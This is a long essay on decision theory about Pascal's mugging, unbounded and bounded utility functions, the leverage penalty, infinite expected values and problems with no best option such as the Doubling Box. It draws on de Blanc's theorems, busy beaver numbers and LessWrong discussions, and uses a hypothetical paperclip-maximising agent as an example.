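In *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a stranger who demands five dollars. The stranger claims that our universe is a computer simulation, and threatens to use magic powers from outside it to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people if he doesn't get the money. The arrows are Donald Knuth's notation for very large numbers. 3↑3 is 3³, or 27, and 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power 27, which is 7,625,597,484,987. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents with that many threes, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger still. The name refers to Blaise Pascal's wager, which holds that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven is worth any finite sacrifice. The stakes in the mugging are finite, but large enough that even a small chance of them outweighs five dollars.

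Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009) tells the story as a dialogue with smaller numbers. Pascal values every happy day of life equally, and the money in his wallet is worth one happy day to him. A mugger claims to have magical powers and offers to repay the wallet with extra days of life. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has these powers and will keep his promise at one in 10 quadrillion (10^16), so the mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion happy days. The deal then has an expected value of 100 days, minus the one Pascal gives up, so he hands over his wallet.

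An obvious reply is that bigger promises are harder to believe. Early in the dialogue, Pascal gives the mugger one chance in 1,000 of repaying ten times the wallet's contents, but a much lower chance of repaying 2,000 times. If his credence always fell at least as fast as the promises grew, the mugger couldn't persuade him by promising more.

Yudkowsky worries that probabilities don't fall that fast under *Solomonoff induction*, a standard way of assigning them. It weights hypotheses as Legg and Hutter weight environments, halving the weight for each extra bit in the shortest program. A sequel, *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), considers a mugger who offers to save a googol lives. A full description of the mugger's home universe and motives would probably take more than 332 bits, so his story has a probability below 10^−100 and the offer is worth less than one life. But if he offers to save a googolplex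 lives (1 followed by a googol zeros), his story would have to be more than a googol bits long to cancel the increase, and specifying a googolplex takes only a few more bits than specifying a googol. Yudkowsky therefore thinks Bostrom's numbers are too small to show the problem, since he would happily put the chance that a stranger has such powers below one in 10^18.

Some readers of the original post replied that the mugger might just as well kill people *because* he had received the money. Another answered that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. Even a very slight tendency is enough, because if paying lowers the chance of the killings by one in a googol, it still saves an unimaginable number of lives on average. One reader objected that anyone who pays will soon attract more muggers. An agent that maximises expected utility already counts that harm, which is tiny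 compared with 3↑↑↑↑3 lives.

The problem doesn't require a mugger, since an agent could think of his story without meeting him. The story doesn't require magic either. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub asks for a pint of beer and appeals only to plausible facts about the long-term future and the minute chance that an everyday action will affect it.

### De Blanc's theorems

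In these stories, one remote possibility outweighs everything else. If there are infinitely many such possibilities, the agent may not be able to calculate an expected utility. Peter de Blanc, who had discussed the problem with Yudkowsky, proved two theorems to this effect.

The setting in de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, is very simple. The environment is a function that takes a whole number and returns another. The agent has tried finitely many inputs and seen the results, and it is considering an input *k* that it hasn't tried. Its utility depends on the number that comes back. The theorem makes three assumptions:

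- *Hypotheses*: the agent gives a positive probability to every computable function that fits the results so far, meaning every function that some computer program could calculate.
- *Probabilities*: there is a computable rule that takes a program's position in a list of all programs and returns a positive number, and the agent's probability for that program's function is never lower than this number. Solomonoff's weights satisfy this assumption.
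- *Utility*: the utility function is unbounded, and its size is always at least that of some computable function that is also unbounded. Any unbounded utility function that a computer can calculate qualifies.

The proof looks for hypotheses whose utility grows faster than their probability shrinks:

1. Let *B*(*x*) be the largest number that any of the first *x* programs returns for input *k*, ignoring programs that never finish. No computable function can stay above *B* forever. If one did, we could add a constant to get a computable function *F* that is above *B* everywhere. A program can refer to its own position in the list, so some program at position *p* returns *F*(*p*). But *B*(*p*) is at least as large as anything that program returns, which contradicts the claim that *F* is above *B*.
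2. For each *x*, take the program that returned *B*(*x*) and rewrite it. The new program repeats the known results for inputs the agent has tried. For any other input, it searches for a number whose utility is at least *B*(*x*) in size, and returns that. It fits all the evidence, so it is one of the agent's hypotheses.
3. By the second assumption, the agent's probability for this hypothesis is at least 1/*q*(*x*), where *q* is a computable function.
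4. *B*(*x*) exceeds *q*(*x*) for infinitely many *x*. In each of these cases, the utility multiplied by the probability is at least 1 in size.

The expected utility of trying *k* is therefore a sum with infinitely many terms of size 1 or more, and such a sum cannot converge. Since bounded utility functions always give a finite expected utility, de Blanc concludes that a computable utility function gives a finite expected utility if and only if it is bounded.

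A second paper, *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009), extends the result to an agent that acts repeatedly and receives a perception after each action. The utility function now applies to the whole infinite sequence of perceptions. It must be *computably unbounded from above*, which means that a program can compute a guaranteed minimum utility from the beginning of a sequence, and that there is no upper limit to these minimums. For example, if utility is the number of paperclips the agent sees, it will be at least 1,000 once the agent has seen 1,000 of them, whatever it sees later. De Blanc proves that every policy then has an expected utility that is either infinite or undefined. If the utility function is also computably unbounded from below, every policy's expected utility is undefined.

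Comparing policies by the difference they make in each world, as Colyvan does with the Petrograd game, doesn't guarantee a sum that converges. In the worlds of this second proof the difference is zero, because the agent gets the same perceptions whatever it does. But a slightly longer program could deliver the good perceptions only if the agent's first action is to hand over its wallet. The differences between paying and refusing would then grow in the same way, and their sum wouldn't converge either.

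The theorems don't refer to physics, which is why they matter for an agent that relies on physical limits. The agent has only finitely many observations as evidence about those limits. Some programs match every measurement ever made and then, starting tomorrow, produce endless paperclips. No past experiment can count against such a program, because it predicts the same results as the standard theories.

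#### What the theorems leave out

De Blanc lists several ways to escape his conclusion. One is for the agent to consider fewer hypotheses and give the rest a probability of zero. But if the agent updates its beliefs in the usual way, no observation can raise a probability from zero. For example, an agent that in 1900 had ruled out every world without absolute time could never have accepted Einstein's theory of relativity.

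Expected utility may also be finite if no computer can calculate the utility function. De Blanc's example is an agent that values the complexity of its perceptions, measured by the length of the shortest program that produces them. Suppose the *i*-th program in a list gets a weight of 2^(−*i*). Specifying its position takes roughly log₂ *i* bits, so utility grows much more slowly than the probabilities shrink, and the sum is finite. However, few agents want complexity for its own sake, and a utility function that counts paperclips is easy to compute.

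The theorems also assume that utility depends only on perceptions. De Blanc compares this to caring about your perception of your family rather than your family itself, and calls it perhaps the most questionable assumption in the later paper. Clippy wants paperclips to exist whether or not it sees them, so strictly speaking the theorems don't cover it.

An informal argument in *The trouble with unbounded utility functions* does apply to such agents. It imagines that our universe is a program with every observation we have made so far written into it. After reproducing them, the program simulates a long happy life *m*↑↑↑*m* times, for some whole number *m*. The program needs a fixed number of bits for everything else and about log₂ *m* more to specify *m*, so its probability is proportional to 1/*m*:

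| *m* | Number of happy lives | Relative probability | Lives × relative probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 1/2 | 2 |
| 3 | A tower of 7,625,597,484,987 threes | 1/3 | A third of that tower |

The expected number of lives is infinite. (Strictly, the probabilities must shrink slightly faster than 1/*m* so that they don't add up to more than 1, but the towers grow so fast that the expectation is still infinite.) Replacing each life with a paperclip gives the same result for Clippy.

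### How physics would have to be wrong

Sandberg and Manheim accept that the physics behind their limits may be mistaken. One reason to think so is the *pessimistic meta-induction*, the argument that our theories will probably turn out to be false because many successful theories of the past did. They reply that new theories usually add to old ones. Newton and Einstein explained gravity better without abolishing it. They say physics will probably change, but that this doesn't show the change will allow unlimited storage. They also think that progress has tended to tighten limits. Newton's mechanics allows kinds of motion that relativity forbids, and quantum mechanics restricts what anyone can measure or control on small scales.

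The record is more mixed than this suggests. A century ago, some astronomers still thought the Milky Way was the whole universe, so our estimate of how much matter exists has grown enormously. Sandberg and Manheim acknowledge that some limits may be looser than we think. They conclude that it is reasonable to give a very small but non-zero probability to laws that allow infinities, which is enough for the mugger's argument to work.

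One commenter on *The Upper Limit of Value* put the probability above 0.1 percent, and thought people's excuses for ignoring Pascal's mugger shouldn't apply to probabilities that high. Manheim answered that physics would have to be wrong "in very specific ways" for value to be infinite, which is less likely than its being wrong at all. That is true, but the probability may still not be tiny. Someone who gave a one in ten chance each to infinite space, permanently fading dark energy and matter that never decays, and treated them as independent, would get a 0.1 percent chance of a universe with room for unlimited paperclips. These figures are only illustrative, but given the recent evidence about dark energy, the one for fading dark energy isn't absurdly high.

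The commenter who cited Smolin's baby universes as a way to have infinite effects also raised the *simulation hypothesis*, that our universe is a computer simulation. Our physics would then describe only the simulation, and the world of the people running it could have quite different laws. The commenter expected most simulations to exist in worlds where computing power is especially plentiful.

Someone objected that the usual argument for the simulation hypothesis undermines itself. Its prediction that advanced civilisations will run many simulations of people like us is based on physics as we know it. If our physics is only part of a simulation, we can't use it to infer what real civilisations can do. The first commenter replied that this weakens the argument without defeating it, because we too build models of worlds with other laws.

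The astrophysicist Franco Vazza calculated in 2025 that simulating our universe, even at low resolution, would take more energy than anyone in a universe like ours could ever use. *Vazza overstates constraints on simulation* (2025) points out that this applies only to simulators whose physics resembles ours, and *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis* similarly argues that Vazza doesn't address the basic premise of the simulation hypothesis. His result does little to reassure an agent with unbounded utility, because the agent is worried about simulators with unlimited resources and the result only makes those with limited resources less likely.

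Manheim also said that anyone who pursues infinite value must neglect the very large finite value that we are almost certain exists, which he found hard to accept, as most people would. This is a reason to doubt the agent's utility function or the rule of maximising expected utility, but it doesn't show that the agent's credence is too high.

Sandberg and Manheim question the rule. Expected value theory is usually *risk-neutral*, so it ranks a 60 percent chance of $200 above $100 for certain. One argument for this is that someone who faces many such choices will almost certainly come out ahead by taking the gambles. Another is that traders can make a sure profit by hedging their risks. Neither argument applies to which laws of physics are true, since there is only one answer and nobody can hedge against it. This objection is good against maximising expected dollars or paperclips, but weaker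 against maximising expected utility in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, because their conditions don't assume that anyone will repeat a gamble, and an agent's dislike of risk is already part of its utility function.

### Probabilities too small to matter

Sandberg and Manheim's other defence is a minimum probability. They imagine that Robert can take $1 for certain or gamble on $100 billion, which he thinks he has a 10^−100 chance of winning. If he chose the gamble and then saw the money in his account, the bank could have made a mistake or someone could have forged the statement. Even if he gathered enough evidence to multiply the odds by 10^50, he would still put the chance that he had won at about one in 10^50. He can work this out beforehand, and they find it absurd for him to choose a prize he knows he could never believe he had received.

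They generalise this into a rule. The strength of any evidence is limited by the number of states the visible universe could be in, roughly *e* to the power 10^123. They say that if an outcome is too improbable for even evidence of this strength to make it believable, its probability is meaningless for making decisions.

Robert's difficulty comes from the kind of evidence he has, not from the number 10^−100. As *Pascal's Muggle* notes, anyone who records 20 coin tosses ends up believing in a sequence that had less than one chance in a million. With 333 tosses, the probability of the sequence is below 10^−100. The general rule allows such beliefs because it sets the minimum much lower.

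The rule solves the problem of infinite sums. Probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so only finitely many separate outcomes can have a probability above any fixed minimum. If each has a finite utility, so does the whole gamble. But the rule doesn't prevent the mugging, because one in 10 quadrillion and 0.1 percent are both far above the minimum. It also relies on current physics to work out how strong evidence can be. In a universe with unlimited room and time, an observer might be able to gather unlimited evidence, so an agent that doubts the limits on matter should also doubt the limit on evidence.

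In *Pascal's Muggle*, the mugger uses a similar idea to demand payment. He asks his victim to imagine the sky splitting open to reveal the mugger at the controls of the universe. The victim admits that this would convince him. The mugger replies that the victim must therefore already give the story a high enough probability for such evidence to make it believable, and that with 3↑↑↑3 lives at stake he should pay now. Yudkowsky answers that if he really saw the sky open, he would reconsider whether his original probability had been reasonable, but that nobody can make him do so by asking him to imagine it. He admits that this is inconsistent, but considers it acceptable in a mind without infinite computing power.

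*Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* (2015) looks for a threshold based on the assumptions behind expected utility theory, but concedes that some arbitrariness remains. With any fixed threshold, what the agent ignores also depends on how finely the possibilities are divided. Suppose an agent ignores everything less likely than one in a quadrillion. Each possible sequence of 50 fair coin tosses is less likely than that, so if the agent applied the rule to each sequence, it would ignore every possible result. It therefore needs a rule for grouping outcomes before it decides which are negligible.

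A threshold high enough to settle the choice between Clippy's machines would be dangerous in everyday life. It would have to exclude a probability of 0.1 percent, and a patient who used it would ignore a one in 2,000 chance of dying from an operation.

### The leverage penalty

An agent could assign even smaller probabilities to stories in which it has enormous influence, instead of ignoring small probabilities. The economist Robin Hanson suggested a reason to do this. Suppose a million people are each in a separate room, and one room has a button that controls what happens to all of them. If you don't know which room you are in, you have one chance in a million of being in the one with the button. The expected number of people whose fate you control is one, however many people there are.

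Yudkowsky calls this a *leverage penalty*. If a mugger says that *N* lives depend on your five dollars, the probability that you are in such a special position should be about 1/*N* or less. The expected number of lives at stake is then about one at most, so the mugger gains nothing by naming a bigger number.

The leverage penalty can require us to reject a well-supported physical theory because the theory would make our choices important, which seems wrong. In *Pascal's Muggle*, a physicist finds simple equations that explain dark energy and fit all the data from telescopes. The equations also imply that our descendants could use dark energy for computing, and so create a googolplex people. Those people would never exist if we destroyed ourselves first, so we would have enormous influence over the future. A colleague who applies the penalty tells her that the equations are far too improbable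 to believe, whatever the evidence.

Evidence can overcome the penalty when the stakes are of an ordinary cosmic size. Yudkowsky supposes that the hundred billion or so humans who have lived so far might determine the fate of 10^80 centuries of future life. The penalty gives anyone a prior probability of around 10^−68 of being one of those humans. But about 226 bits of evidence are enough to reverse that, and our eyes send our brains about a million bits every second. Stakes of a googolplex would require about a googol bits, more than anyone could ever receive.

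Evidence can still affect what the agent does. Suppose the sky opens, and this is a billion times more likely if the mugger is telling the truth than if he is lying. The probability that his story is true rises from 1/*N* to a billion/*N*, so paying him now saves a billion lives on average, whatever *N* is. The agent responds to the strength of the evidence and not to the size of the promise, which seems right. However, it hands over the money while still almost certain that the mugger is lying, and Yudkowsky found this suspicious.

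The leverage penalty alone doesn't make expected utility finite. If the agent considers a separate story for every number *N*, and each story adds one expected life, the total is infinite. Yudkowsky therefore combines the penalty with Solomonoff's weights. A story that takes *n* bits to specify and involves *N* lives gets a probability of about 2^(−*n*)/*N*, so it contributes about 2^(−*n*) expected lives, and the total is finite. He called this his best idea so far, but described the problem as wide open.

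In the discussion of his impossibility result, Paul Christiano objected that the penalty doesn't determine how much we should care about whole universes. One person's decision may be very unlikely to affect 3↑↑↑3 others. But a universe could also contain 3↑↑↑3 people in ordinary situations, all making similar decisions about whether to eat a sandwich. Nobody there has unusual influence, so the penalty doesn't apply, yet the total at stake is just as large. Christiano thought such a universe might be only about 2^1000 times less likely than ours, and had never heard anyone seriously argue that we should be certain the world isn't gigantic. If a universe's value increases in proportion to its population, universes like this will dominate any comparison of how good the world might be.

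This objection is strongest if we think, as one-boxers may, that a choice can count for everyone who reasons as we do. Someone who counts only what their own act causes could reply that they can't affect the other sandwiches. They would still have no finite expected value for the world, though they might not need one to choose.

The penalty is also hard to apply to things that aren't people. *The trouble with unbounded utility functions* asks whether it works only if moral worth depends on being an agent. In a universe with one agent, Clippy, and 3↑↑↑3 paperclips, Clippy shouldn't be surprised to find that it is the agent, since only an agent could wonder about it. Yudkowsky suggests counting every point in the network of causes and effects, including the paperclips, instead of counting only agents. But Clippy would then have to reason as though it might have been a paperclip, and it isn't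 clear why it should.

### Putting a ceiling on utility

De Blanc thinks the simplest approach may be to use a bounded utility function. *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* summarises a supporting argument by Robert Aumann that an agent with unbounded utility would be reckless even with its own life. Few people can imagine a prize that would tempt them to accept a 99.9 percent chance of dying tonight.

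However, a utility ceiling prevents exotic physics from determining an agent's choices only if the ceiling is low enough. If the ceiling is *L* and the agent's credence in exotic physics is *p*, worlds with exotic physics can add at most *p* × *L* to an option's expected utility. With a credence of 0.001 and a ceiling of 500, the exotic machine is worth at most 0.5, so an agent that values a single paperclip at 1 chooses the ordinary machine. With a ceiling of a million, the exotic machine could be worth up to 1,000, and the agent may prefer it.

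A ceiling set at the most that physics allows, say 10^80 paperclips, would avoid distorting any choice the agent could really face, but it is too high to stop the agent from giving up almost anything on an ordinary scale for a 0.1 percent chance of reaching it, since that chance is worth 10^77 paperclips. A ceiling low enough to prevent this would have to be much lower, and would affect ordinary choices in the way that Ord and others dislike.

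### What evidence about physics can change

Physical evidence affects an agent with unbounded utility in two ways. It can lower the agent's credence in unlimited physics, although an exotic prize about ten times larger offsets each tenfold reduction. It can also indicate which exotic possibility to bet on. If telescopes showed that dark energy was fading, Clippy might look for ways to preserve matter and spend less effort on wormholes.

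Even if an agent is certain that value has a limit, the expected value can still be infinite, as in the St. Petersburg game. A commenter on *The Upper Limit of Value* credits Michael Dickens with this point. Suppose Clippy is sure that the number of paperclips has a limit, but thinks there is a 1/2 chance that the limit is 2, a 1/4 chance that it is 4, a 1/8 chance that it is 8, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected limit, which is therefore infinite. If the probabilities fell faster, to 3/4 for a limit of 2, 3/16 for 4, 3/64 for 8, and so on, the expected limit would be only 3.

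Clippy's expected utility is therefore finite only if its credence in a limit falls fast enough as the limit grows. Measurements can rule out many small limits and make some theories with large limits less likely. But for any finite set of measurements and any number of paperclips, there are programs that fit all the measurements and allow more paperclips than that. How much credence Clippy gives these programs depends on the probabilities it started with, and measurements can't establish what those should have been.

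## Problems without a best option, and agents with finite minds

Suppose the Doubling Box exists despite the physical objections to it. Its owner has no best option, because whichever day she chooses to open it, the next day would be twice as good, and never opening it is worth nothing.

In the comments on *The Doubling Box*, jimrandomh simplified the problem by removing the box, the days and the doubling: choose an integer *N* and receive *N* utilons. There is no largest integer, so whatever number you choose, you could have had more. Someone who chooses once and collects immediately still faces this problem, so it doesn't depend on patience, although the story about the box makes it look that way.

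Large rewards don't cause the problem either, as Mestroyer's box with a ceiling of 10 showed. Giles gave a version of the simpler problem in which naming *N* earns 1 − 1/*N* utilons. Naming 10 earns 0.9, naming 100 earns 0.99, and no number earns 1. Stuart Armstrong gives a similar version in *Naturalism versus unbounded (or unmaximisable) utility options* and attributes such puzzles to unlimited options, not unlimited utility.

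One of Armstrong's readers described a problem that has no best option but only two outcomes. You name a whole number *n*, and you go to Hell with probability 1/*n* and otherwise to Heaven. A higher number is always safer, so no choice is best, even though nothing is better than Heaven. Sandberg and Manheim's argument that physics allows only finitely many outcomes therefore doesn't rule out this problem by itself. They would have to add that no device can produce arbitrarily small probabilities, which seems likely if a device can have only finitely many settings.

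### Wine that never stops improving

In 1983 the philosopher John Pollock imagined EverBetter Wine, which continues to improve forever, and asked when we should drink it. An ordinary wine drinker can wait until her bottle is at its best, but EverBetter Wine never reaches that point. Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) quotes Pollock's description and question.

Pollock later argued that everyday decisions are often like this. *Against Optimality* describes a robot that has to deliver a document to either of two offices, the first of which is easier to reach. Going to the first office looks like the best plan, but going to the second and then recharging the battery is worth more. Going to the first and then recharging is better still, and nearly any plan can be improved by adding another useful errand.

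Only a plan for the agent's whole future would avoid this problem, and no real agent could make one. An agent that noticed just 300 yes-or-no facts about its surroundings would have to plan for 2^300 situations, or about 10^90. Pollock concludes that rationality can't consist in finding the best plan. He thinks an agent should adopt good plans and revise them when it finds better ones.

The robot's position is slightly different from that of the box's owner. A robot with finite time and memory can carry out only finitely many plans, so one of them must be best, or tied for best, even if the robot can't find it. Still, the robot's problem means that agents in ordinary worlds also need a way to choose without knowing which option is best.

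### Settling for a good enough option

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, think that when no option is best, there is no single answer to what one should do. We can still rank the options. If God offers to let you live for any finite time you choose, asking for two years is more rational than asking for one, and asking for three is more rational than asking for two. In the 2012 thread, jimrandomh also suggested that a decision theory could return an ordering instead of a choice, but admitted that you still have to pick something.

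Picking an option is fairly easy if utility has a ceiling. In Giles's version, someone who names a million would have gained less than a millionth of a utilon by naming any other number. One reader of *The Doubling Box* imagined deciding how much money to ask for. After much thought, he might reach 100 quadrillion dollars, worth 499 of a possible 500 utilons, and decide he would rather stop thinking about it than gain the last utilon.

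The economist Herbert Simon called accepting a good enough option *satisficing*. The usual reason to satisfice is that looking for something better is likely to lose more than it gains. That reason doesn't apply to the owner of the original box, because she loses nothing by waiting. If she stops at a billion utilons, she gives up a second billion that she could have had by waiting a day.

She can reply that she would have given up even more by stopping on any later day, and that it's unfair to blame her for not doing the impossible. I find this convincing as far as it goes, but an owner who opens the box at once for a single utilon can say the same. That owner ranks far below the one with a billion. The ranking doesn't determine how high someone has to place to count as rational.

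Others think there is no rational answer. Below Armstrong's post, Andreas_Giger asked, "How can utility be maximised when there is no maximum utility?" and replied that it can't. *The Number Choosing Game*, another LessWrong post, argues that perfect rationality therefore doesn't exist, and that there is only an endless series of better and better agents. This follows if a perfectly rational agent must do at least as well as every other agent, but Arntzenius and colleagues needn't accept that requirement. Nisan, who had defended the possibility of unlimited paperclips, compared life to an infinitely tall drinking glass, saying you can complain that it will always be mostly empty or be glad that it holds so much water.

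### Deciding again every day

An owner who names a day and keeps to it will at least get something, but one who decides again every morning may get nothing. Arntzenius and colleagues illustrate this danger with an apple that Satan has cut into infinitely many pieces. Eve decides in turn whether to take each piece. Above all she wants to stay in the Garden, and after that to eat as much apple as possible, but God will expel her if she takes infinitely many pieces. Whatever she does about the other pieces, she is better off taking the first, because one more piece can't turn a finite number into an infinite one. The same is true of every other piece, but if she takes them all, she will be expelled.

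If Eve can commit herself to stopping after a million pieces, she should make that commitment or a similar one. If she can't, and her choice about one piece has no influence on her later choices, Arntzenius and colleagues think that it is rational for her to take every piece and that she loses the Garden because she can't bind herself. By contrast, Bacon (2011) argues in *A paradox for supertask decision makers* that in an infinite series of choices, rationality can require something of an agent at each point without requiring the agent to do it at every point.

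Unlike Eve, the owner of the box can't decide what is best now without considering what she will do later, because if she is never going to open the box, she should open it now. Suppose she can foresee all her future choices, and her rule is to open the box today if she would never open it later, and otherwise to wait. She can't follow this rule every day. If she opens the box on day 10, it must be because she would never have opened it afterwards. But then on day 11 she would also have foreseen never opening it later, and by her rule she would have opened it that day. If she never opens the box, she has broken the rule, because she should have opened it today. So foresight isn't enough, and she needs some way to make a plan and stick to it.

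### Leaving it to chance

In Vladimir Nesov's strategy, the owner tosses a coin every day until it first lands heads. The strategy has infinite expected utility, and she does not need to commit to a date because she follows the same procedure each day.

The coin needn't be fair. If the owner opens the box with probability *p* each day, starting today, the chance that she opens it after exactly *n* days is *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ, and she then gets 2ⁿ utilons. Her expected utility is therefore

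*p* × [1 + 2(1 − *p*) + (2(1 − *p*))² + …].

Each term in the brackets is 2(1 − *p*) times the one before. If *p* is more than ½, the terms shrink and the total is *p*/(2*p* − 1), which is 1.5 utilons when *p* is 0.75 and 3 utilons when *p* is 0.6. If *p* is ½ or less, but not zero, the terms never shrink and the total is infinite.

So by expected utility, a *p* of ½ is as good as a *p* of 1 in 100. But a *p* of ½ gives the owner an even chance of getting a single utilon, while a *p* of 1 in 100 gives her a slightly better than even chance of getting at least 3 × 10^20. The commenter who noticed this would much rather have the smaller *p*, and wondered whether ordinary numbers can represent such preferences.

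We can rank the two without new kinds of numbers, because a lower *p* gives the owner a better chance of reaching any given prize above one utilon. But this brings back the original problem, because every lower *p* is better, there is no lowest one above zero, and at zero she never opens the box. One proposal in the thread was to use the smallest probability that the owner's random number generator can produce, which works only because her equipment is finite.

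Choosing *N* at random doesn't help in Giles's version either. An average of numbers below 1 is also below 1, so for any random method, some *N* does better.

### A ceiling that falls with time

Kindly proposed a utility function that is both bounded and discounted. Something that happens today can be worth up to 1,000 utilons, something that happens tomorrow up to 500, something the day after up to 250, and so on. The owner should then open the box on day 5:

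| Day of opening | Utilons in the box | Ceiling | Value to the owner today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 125 | 8 |
| 4 | 16 | 62.5 | 16 |
| 5 | 32 | 31.25 | 31.25 |
| 6 | 64 | 15.625 | 15.625 |

Kindly added that the owner must be able to commit herself. If she applies the same function afresh every day, then on day 5 she will compare 32 utilons now with 64 tomorrow, when the ceiling will be 500. She will keep waiting until day 9, when the 512 utilons in the box are worth more than the next day's ceiling of 500. By the standards she had on day 1, opening the box on day 9 is worth less than 2.

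Mestroyer answered with the box that improves for a short time and then vanishes. Under Kindly's function, its contents would approach 500 utilons over the next 24 hours. For example, it could hold 250 after 12 hours, 375 after 18 hours and 437.5 after 21 hours, improving each time half of the remaining time passes. Kindly replied that the owner just needs good reactions. Mestroyer had assumed that she can think and move as fast as she likes, so every moment she might choose has a better one after it. The new box avoids Kindly's ceiling because it doesn't need unlimited rewards, but it does need an owner with unlimited speed. No physical owner has that, because there is a limit on how fast anything can change state.

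### The longest wait a finite mind can manage

Mestroyer's own solution is for the owner to treat herself as a physical object with a finite number of states. Suppose her mind changes state once a day, makes no random choices and gets no information from outside. If it returns to an earlier state, it will repeat the same states forever and never open the box. A mind with 10 bits of memory has 1,024 states, so it must open the box by day 1,024 or not at all, and it can wait that long by counting the days.

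A commenter asked whether this meant stopping once the number of utilons became incomprehensible. Mestroyer said no, because the owner only has to count the days. By the time her 10-bit counter is full, writing out the number of utilons in the box would take over a thousand bits. Mestroyer concluded that any finite mind has a best plan, though no plan is best for everyone.

#### Busy beavers

Mestroyer compared the owner to a *busy beaver*, a computer program that runs for as long as possible and still stops. These programs are *Turing machines*, which have a finite number of states and an endless tape divided into cells. At each step, the machine reads the symbol in one cell. That symbol and the machine's current state determine what it writes in the cell, whether it moves one cell left or right, and whether it changes state or halts.

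In 1962 Tibor Radó asked how long such a machine can run from a blank tape before halting. *S*(*n*) is the largest number of steps for any halting machine with *n* states and two symbols. A machine with one state either halts on its first step or repeats the same step forever on new blank cells, so *S*(1) = 1. The next three values are 6, 21 and 107.

*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proves that *S*(5) = 47,176,870. In 1989, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a machine that halts after that many steps, but nobody had shown that no other five-state machine runs longer before halting. The proof establishes whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts, and a program called Coq checked every step of the proof. Showing that a machine will never halt can be very hard, and thirteen machines needed their own proofs. One of them settles into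 a loop only after more than 5 × 10^51 steps, so nobody could have discovered this by watching it run.

If the owner of the box followed the winning machine's program at one step a day, she would open the box after about 129,000 years. The number of utilons inside would have 14 million digits.

No method can calculate *S*(*n*) for every *n*. If one existed, we could find out whether any machine with *n* states halts by running it for *S*(*n*) steps, because a machine still running after that would never halt. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for every machine.

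Even single values of *S* can be hard or impossible to prove. A 25-state machine exists that halts only if it finds an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes. Anyone who knew *S*(25) could in principle use it to settle Goldbach's conjecture, which has been open since 1742. A 748-state machine halts only if it finds a contradiction in the standard axioms of set theory, so if those axioms are consistent, nobody can use them to prove the value of *S*(748). For six states, Blanchard and colleagues give only a lower bound, 2↑↑↑5, which is a tower of twos whose height is itself the value of a tower of 65,536 twos.

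#### Memory outside the mind

One commenter objected that a Turing machine can return to an earlier state without repeating itself, because the tape may have changed. Likewise, a finite mind could count as high as it liked if the world contained an infinite amount of stuff for it to use.

The commenter is right that such a mind needn't loop, but whether its waiting time has a limit depends on what it finds outside itself:

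| What the owner has | Longest wait that still ends |
|---|---|
| A mind with *k* states and nothing else | *k* days |
| A mind with *n* states and an endless blank notebook | *S*(*n*) days |
| The same mind, with a coin or a notebook that already has a number in it | No limit |

(The second row assumes that she uses the notebook as a Turing machine uses its tape, one step a day.) If someone has already written a number in the notebook, the owner can count down from it, however large it is. In the discussion of Armstrong's post, Wei Dai described a way to generate a number with a coin by writing a 1, then tossing the coin repeatedly, adding a zero for every heads and stopping at the first tails. Armstrong asked how this fitted with a theorem that limits the numbers a machine can produce if it always halts. Wei Dai answered that his procedure halts with probability 1, but not always, since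 the coin could in principle land heads forever.

Busy beaver numbers matter only if the owner has unlimited blank paper and no other help. Mestroyer and Armstrong both apply them to minds with finitely many states, but the longest wait is easy to calculate for such a mind without blank paper.

### Armstrong's naturalism

Armstrong's main example is a deal that God offers to someone who has died. One day in Hell earns two days in Heaven, and afterwards the person will spend eternity in Purgatory, which is exactly halfway between the two. God repeats the offer every evening. The offer is good each time, but anyone who always accepts it stays in Hell forever.

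Armstrong suggests that the person sit down and think for an hour. In that time she can consider only finitely many options, so she can estimate the expected utility of each and pick the best. She might decide to leave when she loses count of the days, or on a day chosen at random. If she doubts that she would ever stop, she might refuse the first offer. Or she might accept every offer and count on eventually saying the wrong thing by accident.

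This requires only what Armstrong calls naturalism, the assumption that her decision will result from laws of nature, whether or not they involve chance. She could leave on any of infinitely many days, but what she does in this hour determines which day she leaves, if she ever does, or at least how likely each day is. Some agents will do much better than others because they have more memory or think of better policies. Armstrong accepts that this is unfair, and that a god who could consider infinitely many policies would still have no best one.

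Wei Dai questioned the need for busy beavers when tossing a coin already gives infinite expected utility. He added that even doing nothing might give infinite expected utility, if there is some chance that a being with unlimited powers will one day hand out utility by the same method. Armstrong replied that adding 1 to the coin's number is better, so the agent has to choose between random methods just as it had to choose between numbers.

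That is true, but it causes trouble for his own proposal. If several options on the person's list have infinite expected utility, an hour's calculation will end in a tie. She then needs some other way to compare them, and in the discussion Armstrong could offer only a partial one.

### Whether the owner can be finite if the box isn't

The commenter who brought up external memory anticipated the reply that the owner would eventually run out of things to write on, because the world is finite too. But a finite world couldn't hold the contents of the box either, so Mestroyer seems to apply the laws of physics to the owner but not to the box.

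A finite mind can exist in an infinite world without contradiction. Our brains are small because of how they developed, not because the laws of nature forbid larger ones, and a person who moved to a world with unlimited matter would keep the same brain. Similarly, in Conway's Game of Life, a small pattern can exist on an infinite grid.

But with unlimited matter around her, the owner could make notebooks or build herself more memory, so her memory would have no fixed limit. To keep a limit, we have to stipulate that she can't, as Armstrong does when he supposes that the agents acquire no more resources during their time in Hell. Even with its size limited, her memory would still violate our physics, because she is immortal and it never wears out.

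One reader proposed a more realistic owner, a machine that opens the box when its reliability begins to fall faster than the contents grow. Because the contents double every day, this happens when the chance of breaking down before tomorrow exceeds one half. But the risk of breaking down doesn't by itself give the problem a best answer. If the machine has a constant one in ten chance of breaking down each day, a plan to wait *n* days has an expected utility of 1.8ⁿ, so longer plans are always better, and a machine that kept following this reasoning would wait until it broke.

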